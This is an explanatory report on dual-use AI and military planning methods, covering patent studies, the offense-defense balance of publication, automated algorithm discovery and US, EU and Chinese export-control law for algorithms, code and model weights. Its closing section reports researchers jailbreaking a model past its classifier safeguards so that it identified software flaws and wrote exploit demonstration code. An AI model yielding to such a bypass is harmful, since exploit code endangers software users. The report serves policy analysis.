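Patents cite earlier patents, so researchers can look for civilian inventions that later appear in military ones. In *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) collected 5,365 patents from EU countries, filed under either AI or weapons and ammunition between 2008 and 2018. Of these, 724 cited other patents, making 2,438 citations in all. None of these citations connected the AI class with the weapons classes. Among German companies, they found almost no citations between civilian and defence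 firms. The arms maker Rheinmetall cited its own patents 231 times.

This result conflicts with the common belief that AI moves easily from civilian to military industry, but it is weak evidence about planning methods. European patents do not cover mathematical methods as such. Companies can keep software as a trade secret, and governments can keep military patents secret, as Schmid and colleagues acknowledge. Even a patented program that schedules cargo flights would not normally be classified under weapons and ammunition.

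In a much larger study, *Investigating the capabilities and the competitiveness of the EU*, Caviggioli, De Marco and Scellato (2020) examined 10 million inventions from 2002 to 2015 and identified military ones by company, patent class and keywords. They found that 1.4 per cent of civilian inventions later had a military application. The share was 4.7 per cent for inventions from the United States.

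A small percentage of civilian inventions can still supply a large part of the defence industry, because civilian inventions far outnumber military ones. Caviggioli and colleagues found that 92 per cent of the patents of Exelis, a US defence company, built on civilian work. IBM, Samsung and Microsoft held the most civilian inventions with later military uses. Military inventors were drawing more on computer technology by the end of the period studied. A regulator who screened all civilian inventions would find that most were of no military interest, although a defence company could lose a great deal without access to them.

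Other studies also find that a good deal of technology moves between the military and civilian sectors. Jon Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, studied the movement from military to civilian use and found that military patents spread as readily as civilian ones. This surprised scholars who thought that secrecy, export rules and defence contracting kept the sectors apart. *Guns and butter* examined 116,097 defence patents published between 2012 and 2022 and concluded that the US defence sector has a lasting advantage in drawing on its civilian technical base, though it describes its measure as noisy. The ties have since become closer, and Chatham House (2026) describes commercial AI firms as increasingly part of national defence. However, patent counts cannot show how often military programmers implement methods directly from published articles.

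### When publishing helps attackers more

Publication also reaches people who could use a method for defence. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out when attackers or defenders gain more. Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or cannot apply it. They gain most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A paper mainly helps capable users, code helps less capable ones, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train the model.

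Publication helps defenders if a remedy exists and they can spread it easily. Software companies can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user automatically, so security researchers usually favour disclosure. A drone attack on an oil facility can come from many directions, and nobody has a cheap remedy. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are also hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore suggest, tentatively, that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They do not count the other benefits of open science.

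They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same result, and argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible basis for a shared norm, since otherwise every laboratory could use the same excuse, but it is a poor guide to what one laboratory achieves by not publishing. If nine others are close to the same result and do not follow the norm, the tenth can delay it only slightly.

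Planning methods fit Shevlane and Dafoe's framework awkwardly because every army both attacks and defends. An attacker can calculate which road would be most damaging to close, and a defender can use the same calculation to decide where to store its supplies in advance. The defender benefits only if it has supplies to move and time to move them. Their analysis also excludes military instability, a large part of what people fear from faster planning.

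The Goldilocks zone still helps show who gains. A major power employs specialists who might find a better assignment method themselves, and a militia has no network of radars and launchers to apply it to. The country that gains most is probably one with good engineers and an existing air defence but little research of its own. Applying a published method can be quick. Pytlak and colleagues had Bertsimas and Paskov's assignment method working by the year after its publication.

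### Why a general method might be decisive

A large enough speed-up changes what a user can do. An assignment that takes half an hour to compute is useless against missiles that arrive in ten minutes. If it takes half a second, the defender can compute a new one after every shot. Like the parcel company with a working network, an air force that already has the data, the launchers and the trained crews lacks only the method, and would gain this ability at once from a single paper.

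Computers can now also search for new methods. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve starts with instructions, a simple program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any program for the task. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how language models propose changes to the program, then the system compiles and scores each version and starts the next round from the best correct ones. The system also keeps some variety among them so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

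Google must constantly schedule jobs across the machines in its data centres, and AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for scoring which machine should run each job. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. That is a small share of a very large total, and an air force or a shipping line might value a similar saving.

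Others soon copied the approach. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve's release. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which was run on classic routing, factory scheduling and packing problems. One configuration used only a Chinese model with public weights. Automated discovery therefore makes methods more powerful, but it also reduces the value of keeping them secret. If a rival can use it to find an equally good method within weeks, the 12 months in the two illustrations shrink to a few weeks.

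The user still has to supply the evaluator, which for military planning means a realistic simulator and good data. Even mathematicians find this hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. If an air force left cloud cover out of its evaluator, it would get plans optimised for clear weather.

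AI systems that formulate and solve planning problems unaided would weaken this objection. Such a system would read the commander's guidance, write down the constraints, choose a solver, test the plan and ask about anything missing. It would do much of the integration and staff work in the table, and might cut the 36 months in the illustrations to a few. In the Air Force's DASH 3 trial, the company with the best results first had to clean up the spreadsheets, which a language model could plausibly do. Such a general-purpose model could account for most of a planning capability. It would also be much easier to withhold than a paper, because its owner could keep the weights private and close users' accounts.

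### Why data and organisation might matter more

The best attempt to separate method from data comes from research on language models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from seven stages between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data.

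Patel and Han warn against concluding that methods hardly matter. Many improvements to recipes are meant to keep very large training runs stable, so small experiments cannot show their benefit, and large models may benefit less from carefully chosen data. Their tests also used fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models. At the frontier, computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Techniques that the whole field shared explained only 3 to 10 per cent of the differences between models. A technique that every developer uses can greatly improve all their models without explaining why one beats another, so this low figure does not show that shared techniques are unimportant. Technique mattered more for small models. Among the major developers,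 the computing power needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50. That could be important for an army that wants to run a model offline on a drone or laptop.

Military users have to supply much of the data themselves. ChatBIT's developers, for example, had to add military dialogue to a public model. MP-IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications* reports that a Chinese ordnance research academy filed a patent in October 2024 on combining open-source, human, signals, geospatial and technical intelligence. Civilian laboratories do not publish most of that material.

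Testing adds work beyond the published method, which would be the same wherever the system was used. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how a system trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may fail in the tropics, because engineers keep adjusting it to suit the place where they test it.

Organisations are often slower still. The US Air Force, for example, had repair delays despite decades of good stock models. Scholars whose work Jon Schmid reviews estimate that a civilian product's life is one to a few years and a military product's is decades. Where that holds, keeping a method secret for a year will usually add little delay to a military programme. This may be less true of software that a contractor can update every week.

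### Experiments that would help decide

Patel and Han's design would also work for military planning. Trial organisers could give similar crews the same scenarios and separately vary the method (this year's or one from five years ago) and the data (carefully prepared or raw). If the old method with good data produced nearly as many valid plans as the new one, withholding new methods would achieve little. If the old method failed because it was too slow, the method would matter a great deal. The scenarios would have to include surprises, such as a new kind of missile, because both methods might do equally well on familiar problems.

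Project records could show which of the two illustrations is closer to reality. Armed forces and contractors know when each part of a system was ready and whether work ever stopped for lack of an algorithm. Records from a few dozen projects would be better evidence of the value of secrecy than thousands of patent citations.

Researchers could also measure rediscovery directly by giving a capable team a planning problem and the literature up to a certain date, then recording how long the team takes to match a method that appeared later. Human experts may already know the later method, but an AI model whose training data end before that date would not. Researchers could run many copies of the model with different amounts of computing power and record how many find an equally good method and how soon.

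## How export control law treats algorithms, code and trained models

Export officials classify whatever the exporter wants to send, without having to estimate how soon a foreign army would rediscover the method. They first decide whether the regulations cover the item. Most algorithms are not covered, because they have been published. If the item is covered, officials look for it on the control lists. A covered item that is on no list may still need a licence because of its destination, user or intended use.

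### Published material and fundamental research

The main US rules for dual-use items are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover all items in the United States, all US-origin items elsewhere, and some foreign products that contain or derive from controlled US items. The State Department separately licenses weapons and other items on the US Munitions List under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Many items covered by the EAR don't need a licence. Covered items that are not on the Commerce Control List are labelled EAR99 and need a licence only in particular cases.

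Published technology and software fall outside the EAR. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines these as unclassified material that anyone can obtain and pass on, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. The definition also covers work on its way to publication, so a researcher may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign co-author or a journal's reviewers, provided the researcher intends it to become public if the journal accepts it.

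Two kinds of published material stay under the EAR. The first is encryption software, unless its source code meets extra conditions. The second is files that a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver. The encryption rule oddly covers source code on a disk but not the same code in a printed book. In both cases, regulators seem to have worried about files that work as soon as someone loads them. A published route planner also works as soon as someone loads it, but the EAR have no similar rule for route planners.

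Research results can fall outside the EAR even before anyone publishes them. The fundamental research exclusion, which goes back to a 1985 White House directive (NSDD-189), covers results in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers intend to publish and are free to publish, even if every journal rejects the paper. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* contrasts such research with industrial development and design, whose results companies normally keep confidential.

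Researchers can lose this freedom by contract. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* allows a sponsor to review a paper to protect patent rights, if this causes only a temporary delay, or to prevent accidental disclosure of the sponsor's own confidential information. If a university accepts a clause that lets a company block publication, the results come under the EAR until that restriction ends. Two groups could therefore prove the same theorem, and only the group whose contract restricts publication would have to consider export licences. Separate provisions cover work that the US government funds or reviews.

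The exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs. If a manufacturer shares controlled sensor data with a laboratory, the data remain subject to the regulations even if the laboratory intends to publish all its conclusions.

### Deemed exports

Universities care about these exclusions because an export does not have to cross a border. Under the EAR's "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A conversation can be a release, and so can showing someone source code on a screen. The company or university needs a licence if it would have needed one to send the same material to that country.

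Unlike the EAR, the arms regulations (ITAR) count past citizenships. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that a release under the ITAR is an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, and to any country of permanent residency. If an engineer used to be an Iranian citizen and is now a Canadian one, showing controlled source code to her is an export to Canada under the EAR, but showing her technical data about a weapon is an export to both Canada and Iran under the ITAR.

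The EAR's deemed export rule leaves out object code, the compiled form of a program, which computers run and people can hardly read. A company could let a foreign engineer use its planner and still need a licence to show her how it was written. Trained models fit this distinction badly, because weights are neither instructions that a person can read nor a program that runs by itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that access to weights is probably a release of technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) dates that wording to 1996 or earlier, long before today's AI models.

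Someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not its weights. According to Mayer Brown, BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the supplier transfers no technology or source code. The Commerce Department departed from this view in June 2026, when it required a licence for access to two of Anthropic's models, but it lifted the requirement the same month, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

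### "Required" technology and "specially designed" software

Many entries on national control lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common lists and then put them into their own laws. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) covers software "specially designed" for military use that simulates military operations or supports command and control. It also covers technology "required" to develop, produce, operate or maintain the items it lists. (The Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025) records a newer edition, published in December 2025.)

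"Required" technology is only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for the performance, characteristic or function that the list controls. BIS illustrates this with a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. A manufacturer can reach 399 megahertz with methods A, B and C, and 400 by adding D and E. Only D and E are "required", although the manufacturer uses all five. They stay controlled even if someone later finds a civilian use for them.

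Planning software has no such number. For entries that describe a function, such as an aircraft "for military use", BIS treats any technology peculiar to that function as required, "regardless of significance". A shortest-path algorithm may be the main component of a military planner, but it may be just as central to a parcel company's software, so it is not peculiarly responsible for anything military. A short table of how much fuel a tank burns on sand might be peculiarly responsible for a military function. This test differs from the previous section's measure of a method's contribution, which was what a user would lose without it, and an item can score high on one and low on the other.

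The *Munitions List* uses "specially designed" throughout without defining it. The United States has its own definition. It first covers software whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for a controlled function, along with any software for use in or with a listed item. It then excludes some of it, including software developed as general-purpose, with no particular product or type of product in mind, and software developed for both listed and unlisted products.

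BIS uses the example of a garage door opener to explain the first stage. The opener sends a coded signal that could in principle set off an explosive charge, but its range is short and its coding is simple, so it is not specially designed as a detonator.

To use the releases for general-purpose and mixed-use software, an exporter needs documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts. A start-up whose first business plan names both parcel companies and armies as customers may therefore be in a better position than one that planned to sell only to armies and added parcel companies later, even if both develop the same program.

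The Wassenaar Arrangement's international *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts technology and software "in the public domain", meaning that people may pass them on without any restriction other than copyright. Its dual-use rules also exempt software that anyone can buy from stock and install without substantial help, which probably includes most commercial solvers.

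The Wassenaar Arrangement also exempts "basic scientific research", but this exemption is narrower than the American one for fundamental research. The work must be done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and be "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A university project on delivering fuel more cheaply has an obvious practical aim, so before publication its results could qualify as fundamental research in the United States but not as basic scientific research under Wassenaar. This difference rarely matters for routing, because a general routing algorithm is seldom "required" for anything on the control list.

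### One project, four exports

Suppose researchers at an American university devise an algorithm for routing fuel trucks when some roads may close. They post a preprint and their code online. Two of them then start a company and build a private version, which includes a neural network trained on unclassified US Army records to predict how much fuel each kind of unit will burn. A foreign defence ministry buys the private version and asks the company to help install it.

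| Export | Do the regulations cover it? | Is it on a list? | Do destination, user or use matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | No, because it is published | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Open code | No, because it is published | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Private version | Yes | Probably, if it plans supply during operations | Yes, and they could require a licence even if no list includes it |
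| Help with installation | Yes, if it involves controlled technology or a defence article | Depends on what the company is installing or connecting | Yes |

The preprint and the code are not subject to the EAR because anyone may obtain them, not because of what they contain. If the researchers had released the code only to approved users who promised not to share it, it would not count as published, though it might still qualify as fundamental research.

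The company does not share the private version, so neither exclusion applies and officials have to check the control lists. The Wassenaar definition of an automated command and control system includes "operational and tactical calculations for the allocation of resources among force groupings". A program that divides fuel among brigades during a battle comes close to this definition. A program that schedules tanker trucks between peacetime bases is much further from it and differs little from what an oil company uses. American lawyers would also have to work out whether the program belongs on the State Department's list or the Commerce Department's.

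The tuning causes the company problems under either list. The network that predicts fuel use is the part peculiar to the military function, and the company cannot easily claim to have developed it for general use when its files contain an agreement to receive Army records. The records may also need a licence, because the *Munitions List* covers technical databases specially designed for use with listed military equipment.

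SIPRI similarly concludes that, for AI in general, a basic learning algorithm would in most cases fail the "required" test, even when the finished model that uses it is subject to export controls. An official can learn more from the curated data and the trained model, which may show that the developers meant to achieve something on a control list.

This works well for the fuel planner but badly for a broad language model. SIPRI concedes that models built for many uses may still end up in sensitive military systems. ChatBIT, for example, is a Chinese military tool built on a public Llama model. Its developers in China added the military dialogue that revealed its purpose, and no American exporter ever had that dialogue.

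The Commerce Control List has had an entry for the weights of the most powerful closed models since January 2025. According to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the entry excludes models whose weights are widely available, as well as any closed model weaker than the best of these, even one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. BIS has said it will not enforce the rule that created the entry, but the law firm Pillsbury considers the rule still legally in effect. The fuel planner's small network would be far below the $10^{26}$ threshold in any case.

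If officials decide that the private version is on no control list, it is classified as EAR99, and whether it needs a licence depends more on the buyer than on the program. Under the catch-all controls described by SIPRI, unlisted software needs a licence if it is for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or if it is going to a military user in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. The company could probably sell an unlisted planner to an ally's defence ministry without a licence, but would need one to sell it to the army of a country under such an embargo.

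### Help with installation

The Wassenaar definition of technology includes "technical assistance", such as training, consulting and working knowledge. Controls do not apply to the minimum technology needed to install, operate or repair an item that is uncontrolled or already has a licence. The supplier could therefore normally provide a manual and some help with the planner's settings without a separate licence. Redesigning the planner to supply the ministry's artillery would go well beyond that minimum.

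American arms rules are stricter. eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* covers assistance to foreigners, including training, in the design, modification, operation or use of defence articles. If the planner is on the US Munitions List, installing it for the ministry is a defence service. Connecting an uncontrolled planner to a command system that is a defence article may also be one. Under 22 CFR 124.1, in the same regulations, a defence service needs approval even when everything the engineers teach is public. The company's staff could therefore need permission to explain their own preprint if they did so to help the ministry operate a weapon.

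If neither the planner nor anything it connects to is a defence article, the help probably falls outside this definition. The U.S. Department of State (2024) proposed widening the definition after a review to identify assistance that gives a critical military or intelligence advantage but which the current rules do not cover.

A ministry with good programmers can download the open code and add its own fuel records without dealing with an American company. The law mainly restricts ministries that cannot do this work themselves, which would probably also take the longest to build a working system.

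### Europe and China

European Union law closely follows the Wassenaar wording. The *EU list of dual use items* (2025) controls technology "required" for listed goods and exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain. The preprint and the open code would therefore be treated the same under EU law as under US law. EU law defines an export mainly as sending something out of the Union, so a company that shows source code to a foreign employee in its Paris office has not normally exported it.

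EU member states add their own rules, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) collects. In Belgium, these rules differ by region. Flanders has a decree of December 2025 that covers both dual-use items and technical assistance, while Wallonia has a decree of 2014.

China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers goods, technologies, services and related technical data. The law applies when someone sends a controlled item abroad and when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides one to a foreigner. The second case resembles the American rule on deemed exports. An exporter also needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, or the government has told it, that the item might endanger national security. This condition is much broader than an arms embargo and gives Chinese officials more discretion to stop the sale of an unlisted fuel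 planner.

### Where classification breaks down

The 400-megahertz example depends on being able to separate methods D and E from methods A, B and C, which nobody can do with a neural network. Suppose the company trains its fuel network on delivery vans and then on tanks. The second round of training changes nearly every weight slightly, so no part of the file is specifically military. An official has to treat all of it as "required" or none of it, and the definition is little help in choosing.

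Some states also apply the term "specially designed" more strictly than others, according to SIPRI, and many are unsure how to apply their controls to AI at all. SIPRI recommends that governments publish guidance on when algorithms, data and models meet the two tests. It also recommends that they consider adding particularly sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, to their control lists, with technical parameters for the data and models. Guidance would help honest exporters most. Technical parameters work well for thermal cameras, where an inspector can measure the frame rate, but there is no obvious equivalent for a route planner.

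Even a perfect definition would be difficult to enforce. The network that flew the Delft racing drone has about ten thousand weights, which at four bytes each take up 40 kilobytes, less than most photographs. They can be sent abroad as an email attachment without a customs officer seeing them. The Wassenaar states have agreed that their laws should cover transfers by electronic media, fax and telephone, but a ban on sharing information by telephone is close to unenforceable unless someone on the call reports it.

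Under the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if strong encryption protects it from end to end and nobody deliberately stores it in certain countries, mainly those under US arms embargoes. The rule is sensible, because a company should not need a licence every time an encrypted backup passes through a server in Ireland. The company may still need a licence before it gives a foreign customer the key, but the key is an even smaller file to control than the trained network it decrypts.

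Authorities therefore rely on later investigations, including audits that use digital forensics, and on exporters to police themselves. SIPRI notes that some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters or that the control lists cover their work. The fuel-routing researchers could easily make this mistake. Nothing they did at the university needed a licence, so they might keep sharing code with the same foreign colleagues after founding the company and starting to train on Army records.

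## Government attempts to control particular algorithms and models

SIPRI recommends that governments consider adding sensitive AI technologies to their control lists. Since 2013, several have written similar controls for hacking tools, satellite-image software, recommendation algorithms and large AI models. Each time, officials needed wording that would cover the transfers they wanted to stop without restricting ordinary trade.

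### The 2018 list of emerging technologies

In 2018 Congress gave the US Commerce Department the power to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) asked the public to help the department identify emerging technologies, and listed 14 broad categories as a starting point. The AI category included reinforcement learning, genetic algorithms (which combine and alter good solutions to produce new ones) and planning (such as scheduling and game playing). Logistics technology was a separate category that included modelling and simulation. Together these categories cover nearly every method described so far.

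The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to identify specific technologies within each category rather than require licences for whole categories, and it promised not to extend its authority to fundamental research. It could still have regulated unpublished commercial work, most of which needed an export licence only for embargoed countries, state supporters of terrorism, and restricted users or uses.

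Some headings on the list were much more useful than others. "Flight control algorithms" appeared under hypersonics, so an official at least knew what kind of vehicle to look for, whereas "reinforcement learning" did not indicate any particular application. Genetic algorithms were hardly an emerging technology, because researchers had used them since the 1970s.

Before choosing a technology to control, officials must consider its development abroad, the effect of controls on its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread to other countries. All three considerations weigh against controlling reinforcement learning.

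Reinforcement learning was already an international field in 2018. OpenAI had published PPO, the algorithm used in both Red Force Response and the Delft racing drone, in 2017. Developers based largely in Europe later wrote the free library that the Red Force Response team used. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a variant of PPO that removes PPO's second neural network and instead scores each answer against other answers to the same question.

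The controls could have had a large effect at home. Under the deemed export rule, a company training warehouse robots might have needed a licence before showing its unpublished code to a foreign engineer. The controls would have done little to hold back foreign armies, because an army without that code could still have downloaded PPO.

A particular product of reinforcement learning might be a much better candidate for control. Suppose a contractor trains a policy for long-range air combat in a simulator that uses measured performance data from real missiles. Few other countries could build such a policy, hardly any civilian company would want it, and nobody could download a substitute. But it would probably already count as military software, so the new power would add little.

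BIS received more than 200 comments. Companies and universities complained that the categories were too broad, and asked for narrow definitions, controls agreed with allies and protection for fundamental research. Many warned that if the United States imposed controls alone, customers and researchers would go elsewhere. These groups had an interest in light regulation, but their objections closely matched the three considerations in the law. BIS did not go on to add a general entry for reinforcement learning, planning or scheduling. It used the power for much narrower items, such as software for designing chips with a new type of transistor.

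### Software that learns to read satellite images

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (January 2020) created a very narrowly worded entry, 0D521, for software that trains a neural network to find objects in overhead images or point clouds (sets of measured points that describe a surface). Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada.

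The entry applied only to software "specially designed" for this purpose that had all four of the following features:

| Feature | What it is for | What a developer could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| A graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, to collect examples of the target and of other things | Lets an analyst make training data without programming | Load examples that somebody labelled in another program |
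| Adjustment of the target examples to a common size, colour and rotation | Makes one truck look much like another, so the network has less variation to learn | Leave the examples alone and show the network each one at many random angles |
| Training of a deep convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across an image to detect patterns | Learns to tell the target from everything else | Train a different kind of network, such as a transformer |
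| Detection by matching an object's rotational pattern with the pattern in the examples | Finds trucks parked at any angle | Let the network learn to recognise trucks at any angle |

A program can have or lack each of the four features, which gives 16 combinations, and the entry covered only one of them. Most of the alternatives in the table were already ordinary practice in 2020. The entry covered the training software, but not the trained network or the images. Descriptions in this part of the BIS regulations can identify an item by model number, and the entry's wording reads as if officials had one existing product in mind.

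None of the four features is military. An air force might use such a program to count fuel trucks at an enemy base, and an insurer might use it to count damaged roofs after a storm. The bureau's own examples of objects were vehicles and houses. A supplier selling the same controlled program to both would need a licence for each sale. If the air force's supplier left out the second feature, 0D521 would not cover its program, but the insurer's supplier would still need a licence to sell a program with all four features.

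The entry belonged to a temporary category, in which items stay for a year while officials look for a permanent place on the lists. The government planned to ask the other Wassenaar states to adopt the same control. The Bureau of Industry and Security renewed the entry in 2021 and 2022. According to its *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the software would become EAR99, the label for unlisted items, on 6 January 2023 unless officials renewed the entry again or moved it. The same table lists no later renewal, so most sales became unrestricted again after three years.

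### Hacking tools and the people who repair flaws

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states tried to describe software by what it does. Companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. The new controls concerned "intrusion software", defined as software specially designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. To meet the definition, it must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program runs someone else's instructions.

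The states controlled the products that generate, deliver or direct intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left the software itself off the list; otherwise, anyone who carried an infected phone across a border might have counted as an exporter.

The control on technology for developing intrusion software was a problem because it could delay security repairs. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product normally shows the manufacturer how to exploit it, because the manufacturer has to reproduce the flaw to repair it. Those instructions could also count as controlled technology. A researcher in Texas might therefore have needed a licence to warn engineers in Germany, and the flaw would have stayed unrepaired while the researcher waited for approval.

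Many security companies and researchers objected when BIS proposed American rules in 2015. BIS didn't adopt the proposal, and the United States asked the other Wassenaar states to reopen the text. In December 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". BIS issued American rules in 2021, with a licence exception that covers many cybersecurity exports but is narrower for government users in some countries.

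The amendment did little to improve the technical description. The code that exploits a flaw may be identical whether its author sends it to the manufacturer or to a spy agency. The amendment's exemption depends on why somebody sends the code, which makes the entry partly an end-use control. An entry for software that finds the road whose closure would do the most damage would need a similar exemption, because a defender has to run the same calculation as an attacker.

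### Recommendation algorithms and the sale of TikTok

In August 2020 the Chinese government added personalised recommendation based on data analysis, along with several speech and language technologies, to its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. It did not try to separate military from civilian use when it restricted recommendation algorithms. Two weeks before the change, President Trump had ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok.

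A recommendation algorithm predicts how likely a user is to watch, buy or share each item and shows the items with the highest scores. An online bookshop does this with books, so the wording of the new rules covers much ordinary commerce. The rules also gave Chinese officials a say in the proposed sale that mattered most to them, which was ByteDance's. The company said it would comply, and no sale went through that year.

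In January 2026 ByteDance completed a different deal, in which new investors led by Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX took control of TikTok's American business and ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. A Chinese internet regulator had said earlier that the arrangement would include a licence to use the algorithm. The new company promised to retrain the algorithm on American users' data.

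China's control probably had more effect than the American ones because there was only one seller. The general method was public, and ByteDance engineers had published a paper on a recommendation system called Monolith in 2022. But a buyer of TikTok wanted the working system, including its code, its trained weights and the people who maintained it, which only ByteDance could supply. By contrast, an army that wants a route planner has many possible suppliers.

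American officials see less danger in the same technology. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule mainly about computer chips, exempted commercial recommender systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat". Both governments may be right about their own interests, since China was protecting a valuable company and the United States was trying to slow military AI. But an exporter could not have predicted either decision from a description of the algorithm.

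### Closed model weights

In January 2025 BIS tried to control models by size. It added an entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. For a model with $N$ parameters and $T$ tokens, the entry therefore applied when

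$$6NT > 10^{26}$$

A model with a trillion parameters would cross the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens.

Developers can calculate this figure before training starts, which makes it much easier to apply than the "specially designed" criterion. However, it does not indicate how a model will be used, since customers may use the same weights to prepare a tax return or plan an air campaign.

The exemption for closed models weaker than the best downloadable model was sensible, because a buyer who was denied the closed model could download a better one. It also meant that a foreign laboratory could end the control on an American model by publishing a stronger downloadable one.

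BIS also used the entry to cover cloud computing. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes a presumption that certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorised export of controlled models. This made it risky for cloud companies to rent computers to Chinese customers who were training AI models, even if the companies provided nothing else.

In May 2025, the month in which companies were due to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, so nobody found out how well it would work. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The entry stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

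### Two models by name

In June 2026 the Commerce Department named two products instead of giving a technical description. The American company Anthropic had released one, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, and had given the other, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable has stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests resembling cyberattacks.

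On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to "any destination worldwide" or releasing it to any foreign person, according to News Times (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). He cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence and the emerging-technology power used to produce the 2018 list. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the concern in public reports of what the models could do, but no precedent for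 using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

The order affected more people than its wording covered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers. It had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so a measure that Lutnick justified by the risk from a few foreign intelligence services also cut off every American user.

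### The two accounts

Anthropic says the government overreacted to a minor fault. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws when given the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Someone close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

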